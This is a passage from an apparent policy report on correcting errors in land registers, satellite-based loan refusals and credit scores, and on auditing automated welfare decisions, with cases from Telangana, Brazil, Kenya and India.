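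These precautions would overwhelm a small office if it applied them to every plot. Suppose a registry with 100,000 plots had 20 officers, like the invented welfare agency. They would need 11 years to make a four-hour visit to every plot. If 5 per cent of claims lack a neighbour's signature or have an absent owner, the officers could visit only those in just under seven months. Until an officer visits, the registry could issue a provisional title that lets the family stay and farm but not sell or mortgage the land.

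## Correcting a digital land register

Telangana, the Indian state that cancelled ration cards after faulty software matches, put its farmland register online in October 2020. The register, called Dharani, held digitised copies of old records and did not use AI, but automated decisions such as Haryana's pension checks depend on registers like it. In April 2025 a new government replaced Dharani and the law behind it, and added several levels of appeal. Comparing the register before and after this change gives a rough test of whether adding levels of appeal makes a register more accurate.

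### How Dharani kept old mistakes

The revenue department uploaded the records in 2016 without checking them on the ground, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8-lakh acre gap found in land record, Dharani* (a lakh is 100,000). Most of the data came from surveys of the 1930s and missed decades of sales and inheritance. In some districts Dharani listed 3.28 million acres where the state's basic survey register, completed in 1956, had 2.7 million. Officials had created plot subdivisions for land that did not exist, and the supposed owners drew farm subsidies.

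Suppose two neighbours own a ten-acre plot, one holding six acres and the other four. The first sells two acres. The office adds them to the buyer's account but forgets to take them off the seller's, so the register shows 12 acres. Reddy (2026), in *Agri Land Re-Survey Exposes Huge Discrepancies In Land Records*, names this failure as a major cause of inflated holdings, which a trial resurvey of one village exposed in November 2026.

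Owners who found a mistake in Telangana's Dharani land portal could file an online form to correct it. A speaker quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Bhu Bharati gets great response from people* said there were 33 kinds of form, each costing 1,000 rupees (about $12). The 2020 law provided no appeal if officials refused a correction. The News Minute's *How is Bhu Bharati, Telangana’s new land records system, different from Dharani?* reports that farmers had to go to the civil courts even over a wrong name or acreage. South First's *Dharani portal of Telangana* describes a June visit to the land commissioner's office in the capital, where people from several districts queued every day over such errors.

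Officials also refused applications without explaining why. In July 2024 the revenue minister, Ponguleti Srinivas Reddy, threatened to punish staff who "reject the applications for rejection sake" and told them to give reasons, The Hindu reported. He had a motive to criticise Dharani because his party had campaigned against it, but by then he was in charge of the officials.

### What the new law allows

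The new register is called Bhu Bharati. *The Telangana Bhu Bharati (Record of Rights in Land) Act, 2025* (Telangana Legislature, 2025), which the Assembly passed in December 2024, divides corrections among three levels of official. A tahsildar runs the revenue office of a mandal (a group of villages), a revenue divisional officer supervises several mandals, and a collector heads the district. Under the Act's rules, divisional officers correct errors on land worth less than 500,000 rupees (about $6,000) and collectors handle the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bhu Bharati Portal Goes Live, Replaces Dharani*.

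| Change to the register | Who decides | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered sale or gift, will or inheritance | Tahsildar | Divisional officer, within 60 days | Collector, within 30 days |
| Court order, or an old unregistered sale | Divisional officer | Collector, within 60 days | Land Tribunal, within 30 days |
| Error on land worth under 500,000 rupees | Divisional officer | Collector, within 30 days | Land Tribunal, within 30 days |
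| Error on land worth more | Collector | Land Tribunal, within 30 days | None |

The officials who hear these cases can summon witnesses, demand documents, and accept a late appeal for a good reason. In inheritance cases, the tahsildar must notify everyone the change might affect and hear the applicant before refusing the change. If the tahsildar misses the deadline, the register counts as amended. This protects an heir from a slow office, but it could hurt a sibling who never received the notice.

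None of the three officials is independent of the revenue administration. The Land Tribunal could be, but the Act lets the government choose its members, and until the government appoints a tribunal, the state's chief land commissioner acts as one. An owner whose land is worth more than 500,000 rupees therefore gets only one appeal, from a collector to the commissioner. Only the civil court is sure to be independent, and the owner can sue a rival claimant there. The Act presumes that every entry is correct until someone proves otherwise, and it bars lawsuits against the government over entries.

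Three siblings in Adilabad district have struggled to get a hearing on their claim that officials removed their father's name from the land records in 1994–95 without notice. They applied for a correction in June 2024, and within three weeks an official acting for the collector refused because the records classified the land as the government's. In January 2026 a High Court judge sent them to a civil court. They appealed, and in Telangana High Court's *Writ Appeal No. 344 of 2026* (2026) the judges drew attention to the tribunal in the new Act, which for now might mean the commissioner.

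Farmers' leader Sarampally Malla Reddy told The News Minute that a correction or an appeal still costs 1,000 rupees under the new rules, and asked why farmers should pay for officials' mistakes. People could report old errors only until 13 April 2026, which is little time if owners notice errors as late as they did in Rwanda. The Act lets the government pay for legal help but does not require it to.

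### What happened to the queue

*Landowners in Telangana left in lurch as Bhu Bharati deadlines keep shifting* (Dileep, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the minister put the number of pending Dharani applications at about 245,000. A few months later he promised to clear 926,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bhu Bharati will help farmers*. The higher figure probably includes requests to legalise unregistered sales recorded only on plain paper. Farmers filed about 890,000 such requests in late 2020.

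Between April and June 2025 officials also held hearings in the villages. UNI, an Indian news agency, counted 10,725 hearings and 858,000 applications, an average of 80 per hearing. At ten minutes each, 80 applications would have taken more than 13 hours. The hearings did reach people who could not travel, because officials took complaints in every village.

About 800,000 of the applications came from the last round, which ended on 20 June. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana Bhu Bharati revenue meetings witness 8.58 lakh applications* reports that the minister announced the next day that officials had resolved over 60 per cent of the issues, not counting unregistered sales or land listed as barred from sale. Unless those two groups made up most of the total, officials must have closed many cases within 18 days. Some were surely simple fixes, but officials cannot notify neighbours and hear objections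 in a contested case that quickly. The count would be more informative if it separated corrected entries from refusals and from files sent to another office.

Telangana Today's *Nearly 3,000 applications pending on Bhu Bharati portal in Mancherial* (2025) gives the best detailed figures, which cover Mancherial district. Of 60,602 applications since 2020, officials had approved 29,017 and rejected 21,773 by 21 December 2025, a refusal rate of 43 per cent among those decided. Another 2,790 were pending, and the officials' figures do not account for the remaining 7,000 or so. Officials refused applications for duplication and lack of grounds, so some owners had probably applied several times about one mistake. The totals combine the two systems, so they do not show whether refusals rose or fell under the new law.

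The district's tahsildars and divisional officers held 89 per cent of the pending cases, and the collector held 11 per cent. Ten months later, the collector was still telling staff to investigate pending applications in the field and meet their deadlines, according to Andhrajyothy's *Mancherial* (2026).

State-wide evidence for 2026 is weaker. In April Telangana Today's *Bhu Bharati struggles to deliver promised justice to farmers* (2026) reported that rejections outnumbered approvals, that appeals existed "largely on paper" and that nobody had set up the promised legal aid. The article gave no totals, and the newspaper is seen as close to the BRS, the party that built Dharani. In July a former BRS legislator asked the government for the totals and alleged that it was rejecting 98 per cent of applications, according to Telangana Today's *Bhu Bharati portal faces scrutiny as Telangana orders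 security overhaul* (2026). Mancherial's record makes that figure hard to believe. But the minister was worried enough that month to order a review of rejected requests about unregistered sales, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana officials asked to resolve 'Saada Bainama' land issues* (2026).

Telangana did not have enough staff to handle appeals. The village hearings produced about 1,450 applications per mandal. If each took two hours, one officer would need 1.6 years to finish them, before handling any appeals. The operators who enter changes in the system had gone 15 months without pay by June 2026, according to Andhrajyothy's *భూ భారతి ఆపరేటర్లకు వేతన కష్టాలు* (2026). Some owners still went to court just to get their applications considered. In a case before the Telangana High Court (2026), a judge had ordered an official to consider an application that the owner had filed online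 in July 2025.

The new law therefore seems to have moved much of the queue from the collectors to local offices. This helps owners, because a local officer is nearer and knows the land. There is no sign yet that the law has made the register more accurate. *26.97 లక్షల ఎకరాలు ఏమైనట్లు?* (Andhrajyothy, 2026) reports that Bhu Bharati covered 25 million of the state's 27.7 million acres in August 2026. Some of the gap may be land that the register is not meant to cover, but the trial resurvey shows that individual holdings are wrong too. Appeals correct one entry at a time and only for people who complain. *Telangana Plans Three-Phase Land Re-Survey by March 2027 to Resolve Land Disputes* (Srinivas, 2026) reports that the state plans to resurvey its land by that date. The resurvey would improve accuracy more than appeals do if officials also hear objections before they register the results.

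### Bihar's hearings

Bihar, a poorer state in eastern India, tried a cheaper remedy. Under its 2015 grievance law, anyone with a complaint about a public office gets a hearing and a decision within 60 working days. The hearing officer works outside the office concerned and summons both the complainant and the official responsible. People use the law heavily for land disputes.

In *Something to Complain About*, M.R. Sharan and Chinmaya Kumar tested the law with a field experiment. They helped village representatives from disadvantaged castes file complaints about missing local works, and more of the works then went ahead. The result is encouraging for people with little influence, but a successful land claim, unlike a new drain, often takes something from a neighbour. A hearing officer can press a revenue office to answer a letter or measure a plot, but cannot settle who owns the land.

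Bihar's method would work better for Telangana's delays than for its ownership disputes. Half-hour hearings on all of Mancherial's 2,790 pending cases would take about 1,400 hours, less than one officer's working year. The officer would only have to ask the tahsildar why a case was delayed and set a date for a decision.

### Separating clerical errors from ownership disputes

A correction is clerical if it takes no land from anyone and the registry's own papers show the right answer, as with a misspelt name or a digit missing from a plot number. If two people claim the same acre, the dispute is about ownership, and a clerk should not decide it. *Revenue Officials Cannot Act As Civil Courts In Land Title Disputes* (Vamshidhar, 2026) reports a similar distinction by the Telangana High Court, which ruled on 5 December 2026 that revenue officials cannot act as civil courts in title disputes and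 that government circulars cannot widen their powers.

Telangana divides corrections among officers by land value, which is a poor substitute for separating clerical errors from contested claims. A misspelt name on an expensive plot goes to the collector, while a dispute between two families over a cheap plot goes to a more junior officer. A better rule would let the tahsildar fix any clerical error in a few days, whatever the plot is worth, and send every contested claim to someone more senior.

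Some errors that look clerical can be corrected only by measuring the land. In the example of the ten-acre plot, the sale deed shows that the seller should have four acres instead of six, so a clerk could correct the entry after notifying him. If there were no deed and an official had invented the extra two acres, someone would have to measure the plot and tell one of the three holders that part of their recorded land does not exist. The neighbour's four acres are correct in both cases. Telangana Today reports that officials routinely reject applications because of a mismatch with the old survey register, even when the owner has a deed, which penalises owners like the neighbour for somebody else's error.

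Software could prevent many of these mismatches. The Act requires the tahsildar to delete sold land from the seller's account, but staff have often failed to do so. The system could reject any entry that adds two acres to one account without removing the same two acres from another, as a bank does with a transfer.

Officials may misclassify a dispute as a clerical error because they are rushed or bribed. In one case published by LatestLaws, rival claimants complained that a court had ordered action on a correction without making them parties, although they had been parties to earlier cases over the same land. The registry should therefore notify the neighbours and everyone named in the record before changing the recorded area or owner, and treat the case as an ownership dispute if anyone objects.

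People without documents also need help. Palle Venkataiah, a landless Dalit (a member of the castes once called untouchable) in the village of Salaarnagar, did not file a claim at the hearings because his family had farmed the land for generations without documents and he expected officials to ask for them, according to The Siasat Daily's *In Salaarnagar, a slow undoing of Dharani errors under Bhu Bharati*. A form that accepted the names of two elders in place of documents would have given him something to enter.

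### Freezing sales during a dispute

If the wrongly registered owner can sell during the dispute, the rightful owner may win against someone who no longer has the land. The new Act has no general freeze on sales, but courts can order one. In a case that LatestLaws published, a judge gave officials 30 days to decide on a woman's request to correct a wrong entry and told one of them not to accept certain new documents in the meantime.

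A freeze also gives power to whoever can impose it. Suppose a farmer has to sell a field worth 800,000 rupees to pay for an operation. A neighbour with no real claim files an objection, the buyer backs away, and the neighbour offers to withdraw it for 50,000 rupees, which the farmer may well pay. Something similar already happens in Telangana without a freeze. Some heirs of people who sold land on plain paper long ago now demand money before they will help the buyers register it.

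Under section 22A of India's Registration Act, state officials can block sales of land, such as government plots, by putting it on a prohibited list. In August 2026, owners feared that officials had listed their land without telling them, and the online list was incomplete and hard to search, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Section 22A woes deepen as incomplete prohibitory list reappears on portal*. Telangana's chief minister told officials to check any listed plot within two days if its owner had already booked an appointment to register a sale. He also warned owners about brokers offering to sort out a listing, South First's *Section 22A row intensifies in Telangana* reports.

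Telangana Today reports that the government is also considering charging about 15 per cent of a property's official value to remove it from the list. If the fee applied to plots listed by mistake, the owner of a plot officially valued at 500,000 rupees would pay about 75,000 rupees to correct the state's error.

A safer freeze would begin only when the claimant produced a document or two named witnesses, and would end after 30 days unless an officer gave written reasons for extending it. The owner could keep farming the land. The registry would tell the owner on the first day who had objected and why, and would not accept a second objection from the same person without new evidence. Requiring a deposit would deter poor families, as fees do, so claimants who lied could instead have to pay the owner's losses afterwards.

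Thirty days is short for an office with a backlog, and some genuine claims would expire before an officer heard them. If officers can't reach a case in time, the registry could let the sale proceed but note the dispute on the title, so that the buyer knows the risk.

### Keeping the paper

Bhu Bharati's designers kept physical records in revenue offices alongside the digital ones. If someone alters a digital entry, an older page can show the earlier entry and who signed it. The siblings in Adilabad need such a page from 1994. Paper also protects against tampering by insiders. In July 2026 the state formed a committee to investigate complaints that the ownership of plots had changed overnight, and ordered a new system because Bhu Bharati used technology similar to Dharani's.

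Old paper records can also be wrong or out of date. Telangana Today reports that officials have used decades-old registers to block sales of land that the state had long recognised as private. An old page should count as evidence of what happened at the time, but a later deed should normally outweigh it. Scanning the pages would let a tahsildar check them without going to the archive. The office should still keep the originals, because a scan can be swapped for another as easily as any other file.

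### Paying for errors that cannot be undone

Sometimes the land has passed to a buyer who checked the register and paid a fair price. Either the buyer or the original owner must then bear a ruinous loss. The Act lets the owner sue the rival but not the government. It punishes officials who tamper with records but does not provide for compensation.

England's land registry compensates people for losses caused by mistakes in its register, and a poorer state could afford a modest version. Suppose 100,000 plots a year change hands at an average of 500,000 rupees, and one sale in 2,000 leaves an innocent person with an irreversible loss. Paying those 50 people in full would cost 25 million rupees, or 250 rupees per sale, 0.05 per cent of the average price. Error rates in a register as poor as Telangana's could be many times higher. At one sale in 100, the charge would be 5,000 rupees, or 1 per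 cent, and would probably push more buyers into unregistered sales. The state would then have to pay for old errors from its own budget until the resurvey had removed most of them.

Money does not replace a home, so whoever lives on the land or farms it should usually keep it, unless they stole it, and the other claimant should receive its market value. Fraudsters could invent a victim and share the payment with a clerk, so an officer from another district should visit the land before the compensation fund pays. The state should recover the money from anyone who profited from the fraud. The registry could also use the payments to measure what its mistakes cost, which it cannot do by counting closed applications.

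## Contesting a loan refusal based on satellite data or a credit score

A bank may also refuse a farmer a loan because of errors in registered boundaries. Under a Brazilian rule on subsidised farm credit, a bank must check whether satellite images show clearing of native vegetation on the property since 31 July 2019. If they do, the bank must refuse the loan unless the owner shows that the clearing was lawful, that it never happened or that the damage is being repaired.

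The National Monetary Council, which consists of the finance and planning ministers and the head of the central bank, approved the rule in December 2024. The Brazilian news outlet Repórter Brasil reports in *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (2026) that the council has since postponed it twice. Banks applied it to larger farms for only six weeks, from 1 April to 12 May 2026, and have to start again in January 2027.

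### How a farm gets onto the list

The check combines two sets of data. PRODES, a programme of Brazil's space research institute INPE, maps cleared land from satellite images every year. The rural environmental registry, known as the CAR, holds the outline of each property as its owner declared it.

The environment ministry's methodology note, *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima), explains how the ministry turns these data into a list for the banks. Software repairs faulty property outlines, lays the clearings over them and adds up the overlapping hectares for each property. A farm fails the check if the total exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 hectares in the Cerrado savanna or the Pantanal wetlands, or 2 hectares in the rest of the country. If the owner's registration is suspended or cancelled, the farm fails with any amount of clearing.

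The ministry left out farms of up to four fiscal modules (a module is 5 to 110 hectares, depending on the municipality). It also left out land reform settlements and the territories of traditional communities, because their registered outlines cover many small family plots.

This procedure does not test whether a clearing was legal. The ministry acknowledges this and warns that an overlap creates no presumption of an offence. A farmer who cleared ten hectares with a permit therefore gets the same flag as a neighbour who cleared ten without one. Before the rule took effect, researchers working with the Finance Ministry tried to match clearings with permits, but they could not fully capture the permits that state agencies had issued, according to Ministério da Fazenda's *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (2025).

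A wrong boundary can also produce a flag. Suppose an Amazon farmer drew a one-kilometre side of her property 100 metres too far out. If her neighbour has cleared that strip, the software adds ten hectares of his clearing to her farm, and she fails the check. The 6.25-hectare limit protects her only against smaller errors. The Amazon images have 30-metre pixels, so an outline drawn one pixel too far out along two kilometres would add six hectares, which is below the limit.

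Some deforestation alerts are wrong. *Restrição de Operações de Crédito Rural por Incidência de indício de desmatamento* (Goulart, Rios and Ananias, 2026), a guide for the farm lobby CNA, describes farmers who lost access to credit and insurance after removing an old orchard, ploughing fallow land or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. The guide gives no figure for how often this happens. André Nassar, who heads the association of soy processors, writes in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização* (2026) that false alerts are exceptional in the Amazon, in his experience, but he agrees with farm groups that they recur in the Cerrado. His members buy crops from flagged farms, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he also defends PRODES as perhaps the best system of its kind in the world.

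### Which documents clear a flag

The owner gives her evidence to the bank. What she needs depends on why the farm is on the list.

| What happened | What the owner has to show | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| She cleared the land with permission | The clearing permit | The environmental agency that issued it |
| She cleared it without permission and is putting it right | A recovery plan or a signed commitment to regularise the land | The state environmental agency has to sign the commitment |
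| Nobody cleared native vegetation after July 2019 | A technical report | A hired expert, or INPE |
| The clearing is on a neighbour's land | A technical report on the overlap, and preferably a corrected registration | A hired expert and the registry |

A bank may have to reject a genuine permit because of its issue date. The National Monetary Council's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) lets banks accept one older type of land-use authorisation only if the agency issued it before 15 March 2026.

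No single institution controls the whole answer. The bank decides on the loan but cannot change the list. The environment ministry makes the list but refers anyone who disputes a satellite alert to INPE, which has its own objection procedure. INPE can correct the map but has no power over the loan. Nassar says INPE's reports take so long that they can jeopardise the credit.

A delay can hurt a farmer as much as a refusal, because crops have to be planted at a certain time and a loan that arrives two months late may be useless that year. In its lawsuit against the rule, the CNA complained that banks had no fixed deadline for examining a farmer's documents and that lending stopped completely until they had done so, according to DATAGRO, a Brazilian agricultural consultancy.

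State agencies are slow too. They are supposed to analyse every registration in the CAR, but had done so for only 7.2 per cent, according to Goulart and colleagues. So for more than nine farms in ten, the software uses an outline that no official has checked. The government has acknowledged these delays in a related rule. Until June 2027, a farmer whose land is under an official ban for illegal clearing can still borrow if she is actively regularising the land and the agency has not yet analysed her registration.

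### The case for the rule

Researchers at the Climate Policy Initiative and the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro traced to individual properties 567.7 billion reais in subsidised Brazilian farm loans made from 2020 to 2024. About 17 per cent of the money, some 97 billion reais, went to properties where PRODES had found clearing of native vegetation between 2020 and 2023.

That figure includes lawful clearing, so it does not measure illegal lending. It also counts any property with more than one hectare cleared, a stricter limit than the ministry's. When the researchers counted only the plots that the loans financed, the share fell to 7 per cent. But borrowers declare those plots themselves and have a reason to draw them around land that is already open, which is a good argument for checking the whole farm.

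Cardoso (2026), in *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais*, reports that the mapping network MapBiomas linked 831,000 loans, about 15 per cent of public farm credit from 2019 to 2025, to properties with alerts for clearing or degraded vegetation. Repórter Brasil found farms in Mato Grosso that received subsidised loans in 2026 that might have been refused if the rule had taken effect on time.

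Without the satellite check, banks mainly have to rely on official bans, which cover a small part of the clearing, because they could not send someone to every farm. The CNA objects that the rule reverses the burden of proof, and it is partly right. The state should look up its own permits, as Telangana should have looked up Bismillah Bee's supposed car, but the farm's owner is better placed to show that the missing trees were an orchard.

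### Refusals without a count of appeals

Figures on how much credit lenders refuse are easier to find than figures on how many owners contest a flag. Jornal de Brasília's *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras com* (2026) reports that the state development bank, BNDES, which runs its own check, refused 1.1 billion reais of credit after receiving 5,592 active alerts between February 2023 and April 2026. Repórter Brasil's *Bancos cortam R$ 50 mi de crédito subsidiado ao agro por casos* (2026) reports that banks have withdrawn about 50 million reais of subsidised credit over deforestation and slave labour. The central bank began to publish data on these loans only after the reporters asked for it.

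These totals don't show how many owners objected or how many were right. Neither the Finance Ministry's case for the rule nor the CNA's guide to contesting it gives the number of farms on the list. The banks could supply most of the missing data by recording, for each flagged application, when the owner sent her documents, when the bank decided and when the loan was paid out. INPE could add how many disputed alerts it had withdrawn in each region. If Nassar is right about the Cerrado, these figures would show it within a season.

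### The Supreme Court case and the postponement

On 15 April 2026, two weeks after the check began, the CNA asked Brazil's Supreme Federal Court to suspend it. The lobby argued that the rule punished farmers before they could defend themselves. The case went to Justice Gilmar Mendes. On 12 May, before the new season's harvest loans, the National Monetary Council postponed the check. It will now apply from 4 January 2027 to farms of more than 15 fiscal modules, from 1 July 2027 to farms of more than 4 and up to 15 modules, and from 3 January 2028 to smaller farms, settlements and traditional communities.

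It makes sense for an administration with few staff to check the largest farms first. The Finance Ministry reported that 85 per cent of the properties that might be blocked were smaller than four modules, but that they accounted for only 33 per cent of the cleared area, so the average larger property had about 11 times as much clearing as the average smaller one. Starting with the larger farms would cover two thirds of the clearing and involve only 15 per cent of the possible disputes.

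Farm groups want more than a delay. Nassar describes a Senate bill that would stop banks from using PRODES to check for clearing, and a lower house bill that would ban penalties based on remote detection and require notice first. He thinks both would leave the system as only a source of information. He would keep it and give farmers a quick way to become eligible again, as buyers of cattle and grain in the Amazon already do under agreements that use the same alerts.

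### Settling disputes before planting

Because the ministry's list exists before anybody applies for a loan, banks could write to flagged customers months before planting, with a map of the disputed patch, its size and the year of the alert. Farmers would have time to find their permits, and banks would not have to process every objection in the same few weeks.

Suppose 10,000 farmers each dispute an alert, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare older and newer images of each patch. Two analysts could do the work, about 3,300 hours, in a year. If all the disputes arrived in the two months before planting, handling them in that time would take 11 analysts. Software could clear the farms whose alerts match a state permit, but it should not reject the others, because the permit data are incomplete.

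Banks could also lend while a dispute is open. Farm credit contracts must already let the bank reclassify a loan if the borrower breaks the environmental rules, which in practice means she loses the subsidised interest rate. Suppose a farmer borrows 100,000 reais at a rate eight percentage points below the market. If the bank refused her by mistake, she could lose a harvest, whereas three months of subsidy would cost 2,000 reais, which the bank could recover if her documents turned out to be worthless.

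This would be too generous to someone who is still clearing forest. The Climate Policy Initiative found that 8.4 per cent of the subsidised credit went to properties where land was cleared after the loan. A bank could limit the arrangement to owners who provide some evidence at the start and have no new alert. It should also be careful with redrawn boundaries, because an owner can escape a correct flag by moving the outline or registering the land again. The registry should keep the old outline and compare the new one with the neighbours' outlines before the bank accepts it.

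### Scores based on phone records

A satellite alert refers to a place that someone can inspect, but lenders that score people by their phone use often give refused applicants nothing comparable to dispute. M-Shwari, a Kenyan service launched in 2012 by the phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa, bases small-loan decisions partly on records of phone and mobile-money use.

Tavneet Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and William Jack measured the effects of loan refusals by comparing people just above and just below M-Shwari's credit score cutoff. About 34 per cent of those who qualified took a loan. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to forgo spending after a shock such as an illness.

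The comparison works because people just above and just below the cutoff are almost alike, which also makes a refusal near the cutoff close to arbitrary. As in Togo, a refused market trader whose phone records are correct can win her appeal only with other evidence, such as her savings group's book or a supplier's receipts.

A lender that cannot afford to read such papers could let refused applicants appeal by taking and repaying a very small loan. If it lends 500 shillings (about $4) to each of 1,000 applicants and 30 per cent never repay, it loses 150 shillings per applicant. A half-hour review by an officer paid 300 shillings an hour would cost the same. Applicants who repay would qualify for a larger loan. The lender should not report those who don't to a credit bureau, or an appeal could leave them worse off than the refusal did.

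### The right to have a person look again

Data protection laws in Kenya, South Africa and Brazil give people rights against decisions made by software alone, but what a refused borrower can demand differs by country.

| Law | What she can ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Data Protection Act 2019, section 35 | Written notice that software decided alone, then reconsideration or a new decision not made solely by software | The ban on such decisions does not apply if she consented or if a contract requires them |
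| South Africa, Protection of Personal Information Act 2013, section 71 | A chance to argue her case, and enough information about the logic to do so | Covers only profiling, though creditworthiness is on the list |
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law 2018, article 20 | A review, and clear information about the criteria | Lenders can invoke trade secrets, and the reviewer need not be a person |
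| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Correction of her data and an answer to a complaint | No right to have an automated decision reviewed |

Brazil's Congress passed a clause requiring a human reviewer, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in 2019. A Brazilian lender can therefore answer a request for review by running the software again, as South Africa's grant tribunal does with appeals. The Kenyan wording is better for borrowers because they can insist on a new decision that involves a person.

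All three rights apply only if the software decided alone, so a lender may argue that they do not apply because an employee approved the list of refusals. The European Union's highest court limited a similar argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Courts in Nairobi or Pretoria do not have to follow that ruling, but could adopt its reasoning.

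The rights would also do little for the Brazilian farmers. Brazil's law protects only people, so a company-owned farm has no claim under it. An individual farmer could ask her bank to review the refusal, but the bank would check the same list.

### What regulators have punished

Complaints about loan apps in Kenya have led to fines for harassment rather than for unfair refusals. In September 2023 the data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran the apps KeCredit and Faircash, 2,975,000 shillings (about $20,000) for using contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages and make threatening calls. A refusal is harder to contest because the applicant sees only the decision, while people who receive threats know that something is wrong and have the messages to prove it.

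Other regulators also issued their first fines over equally visible failures. South Africa's Information Regulator fined the justice department 5 million rand in July 2023, after it ignored an order to fix lapses in its computer security. In the same month, Brazil's data protection authority fined a small firm, Telekall Infoservice, 14,400 reais after it offered contact lists for political messages on WhatsApp.

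In 2024 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for ordinary federal law, held that a driver removed from a ride-hailing app can demand a review of an automated decision. The driver who brought the case still lost, because the judges accepted that a platform may suspend a driver at once for serious misconduct and hear the defence afterwards. A refused borrower could cite the judgment, although few would hire a lawyer over a loan of 500 reais.

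Ordinary credit law may be more useful to a refused applicant. Under section 62 of South Africa's National Credit Act, a lender must give the main reason for a refusal in writing if the applicant asks. If a bad credit report was the cause, the lender must also name the bureau that supplied it. Whether software or an official made the decision, the applicant then knows which record to dispute.

India has no right against automated decisions, but it does penalize slow handling of credit record complaints. Since April 2024, a Reserve Bank of India order has required lenders and credit bureaus to pay a person 100 rupees (about $1.20) for each day beyond 30 that they take to resolve her complaint. The rule covers only errors in the record, so she still has to apply for the loan again after the lender corrects the entry.

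## Finding errors nobody appeals and repairing errors that affect thousands

India's daily penalty for slow corrections helps only people who notice an error in their credit record and complain. Many people who lose a benefit, a loan or a plot by mistake never do. An agency that wants to find them has to look for errors itself, and can start by phoning people to ask whether they got what they were due.

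### Phoning farmers in Telangana

In May 2018 Telangana began paying landowning farmers 4,000 rupees (about $55) per acre before each growing season. The state had no bank details for its 5.7 million farmers, so agricultural officers handed out cheques at village meetings. A farmer who missed the meeting had to collect the cheque from an office, which required signatures from two officials.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring*, tested whether officers would deliver more cheques if they knew someone would phone the farmers. A lottery picked 122 of the state's 498 officers. The agriculture commissioner told them by video conference that a call centre would interview at least 100 of their farmers and that their supervisors would see the results. The other officers received no such announcement. Callers completed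 22,127 interviews of about four minutes each, and the researchers measured the effect using bank records, which covered every farmer.

Without monitoring, 83 per cent of farmers eventually cashed their cheques. Monitoring raised that share by 1.3 percentage points, which cut the number of farmers who never cashed them by 7.8 per cent. On-time payments rose by 2.4 percentage points. The smallest landowners gained most, and farmers with no listed phone number seem to have gained as much as the rest. Monitoring cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. The supervisors' reports came out after almost all the cheques had gone, so the officers must have worked harder because they expected someone to check.

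The effect cost little to achieve but was small, and about one farmer in six still got nothing. The farmers' answers matched the bank records in 89 per cent of cases. The researchers consider that accurate enough to show which officers need prompting, but not to discipline anyone after one round. The call centre also tried automated calls but dropped them because the system recorded answers badly. Voice software has improved greatly since then, so an agency could try automated calls again and have people repeat some of them to check the answers.

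The callers phoned only people on the list of those entitled to money, so they missed farmers whom the land register had left out. A welfare agency therefore has to phone people it has refused or removed as well as those it pays. It can't rely on a complaint line to find them. Indians registered only 8,292 complaints about subsidised food between 2012 and 2016, although the system serves hundreds of millions of people and about a third of the food didn't reach those it was meant for.

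### Public audits of India's rural jobs scheme

India's rural jobs scheme offers poor households paid work on local projects, and its law requires public audits. Auditors compare the official wage records with what workers say they did and received, and officials then have to answer in front of the village. Andhra Pradesh had held six rounds of these audits since 2006 in more than 21,000 village councils, according to *Spectators or Participants* (Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta, 2019).

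*Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (Afridi and Iversen, 2014) found that repeated audits were good at detecting irregularities but did not deter them. The amount lost per wage irregularity fell modestly, but irregularities over building materials rose, perhaps because dishonest officials moved to a part of the budget that workers had less reason to watch. The paper concluded that the scheme needed deadlines for punishing offenders and following up findings.

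Telangana's officers faced no formal penalty either, but that trial covered a single season, shortly before an election, when the government badly wanted the money delivered. Over several years, officers might have stopped caring about the calls if they saw that bad reports had no consequences.

Public audits would suit some automated decisions. If an official in Haryana had read out the names of villagers the database listed as dead, neighbours would have corrected the list within minutes. Reading out people's estimated incomes would humiliate them, so the agency should check those privately.

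### A random check of refusals

An agency can find individual errors through phone calls and village meetings, and estimate how many errors there are by visiting a random sample of refused households. The invented agency refuses 300,000 people. Visiting 400 of them at four hours each takes 1,600 hours, or about half a month of work for its 20 officers.

If *p* is the share of visited households that the agency wrongly refused and *n* the number of visits, the margin of error is

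1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 visits, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points. If officers find 104 wrong refusals (26 per cent), the true rate is probably between 22 and 30 per cent, or 65,000 to 91,000 people. The result would be about as precise if the agency had refused three million people. Halving the margin takes four times as many visits.

Households that officers can't find make the error rate more uncertain than the size of the sample does. Suppose 60 of the 400 are missing and 88 of the other 340 are eligible. The error rate is 22 per cent if the agency was right about all the missing households and 37 per cent if it was wrong about all of them. Officers should go back for them instead of replacing them with neighbours, because a family may be away for the same reason it is poor, such as a hospital stay or a search for work.

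A sample of 400 also gives only rough estimates for small groups. If it includes 40 widows, the margin of error for widows is about 14 points. An agency that suspects its software treats widows badly has to visit more of them.

### What error rate should stop the system

The answer depends on how much worse it is to wrong a family than to overpay one. Suppose that cutting off an ineligible household saves the treasury 960 rupees a month and that cutting off an eligible one costs the family the same amount. If the government counts a rupee lost by a poor family as *w* rupees of its own, the cancellations do more harm than good when

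p > 1 ÷ (1 + w)

The limit is 50 per cent with a weight of 1, 25 per cent with a weight of 3 and 10 per cent with a weight of 9. A limit of 10 per cent seems reasonable for cancelled support and claimed debts, because a family that loses its food may also have to borrow, sell animals or take a child out of school. The government should publish its limit before the visits start, or it may be tempted to choose one just above the result.

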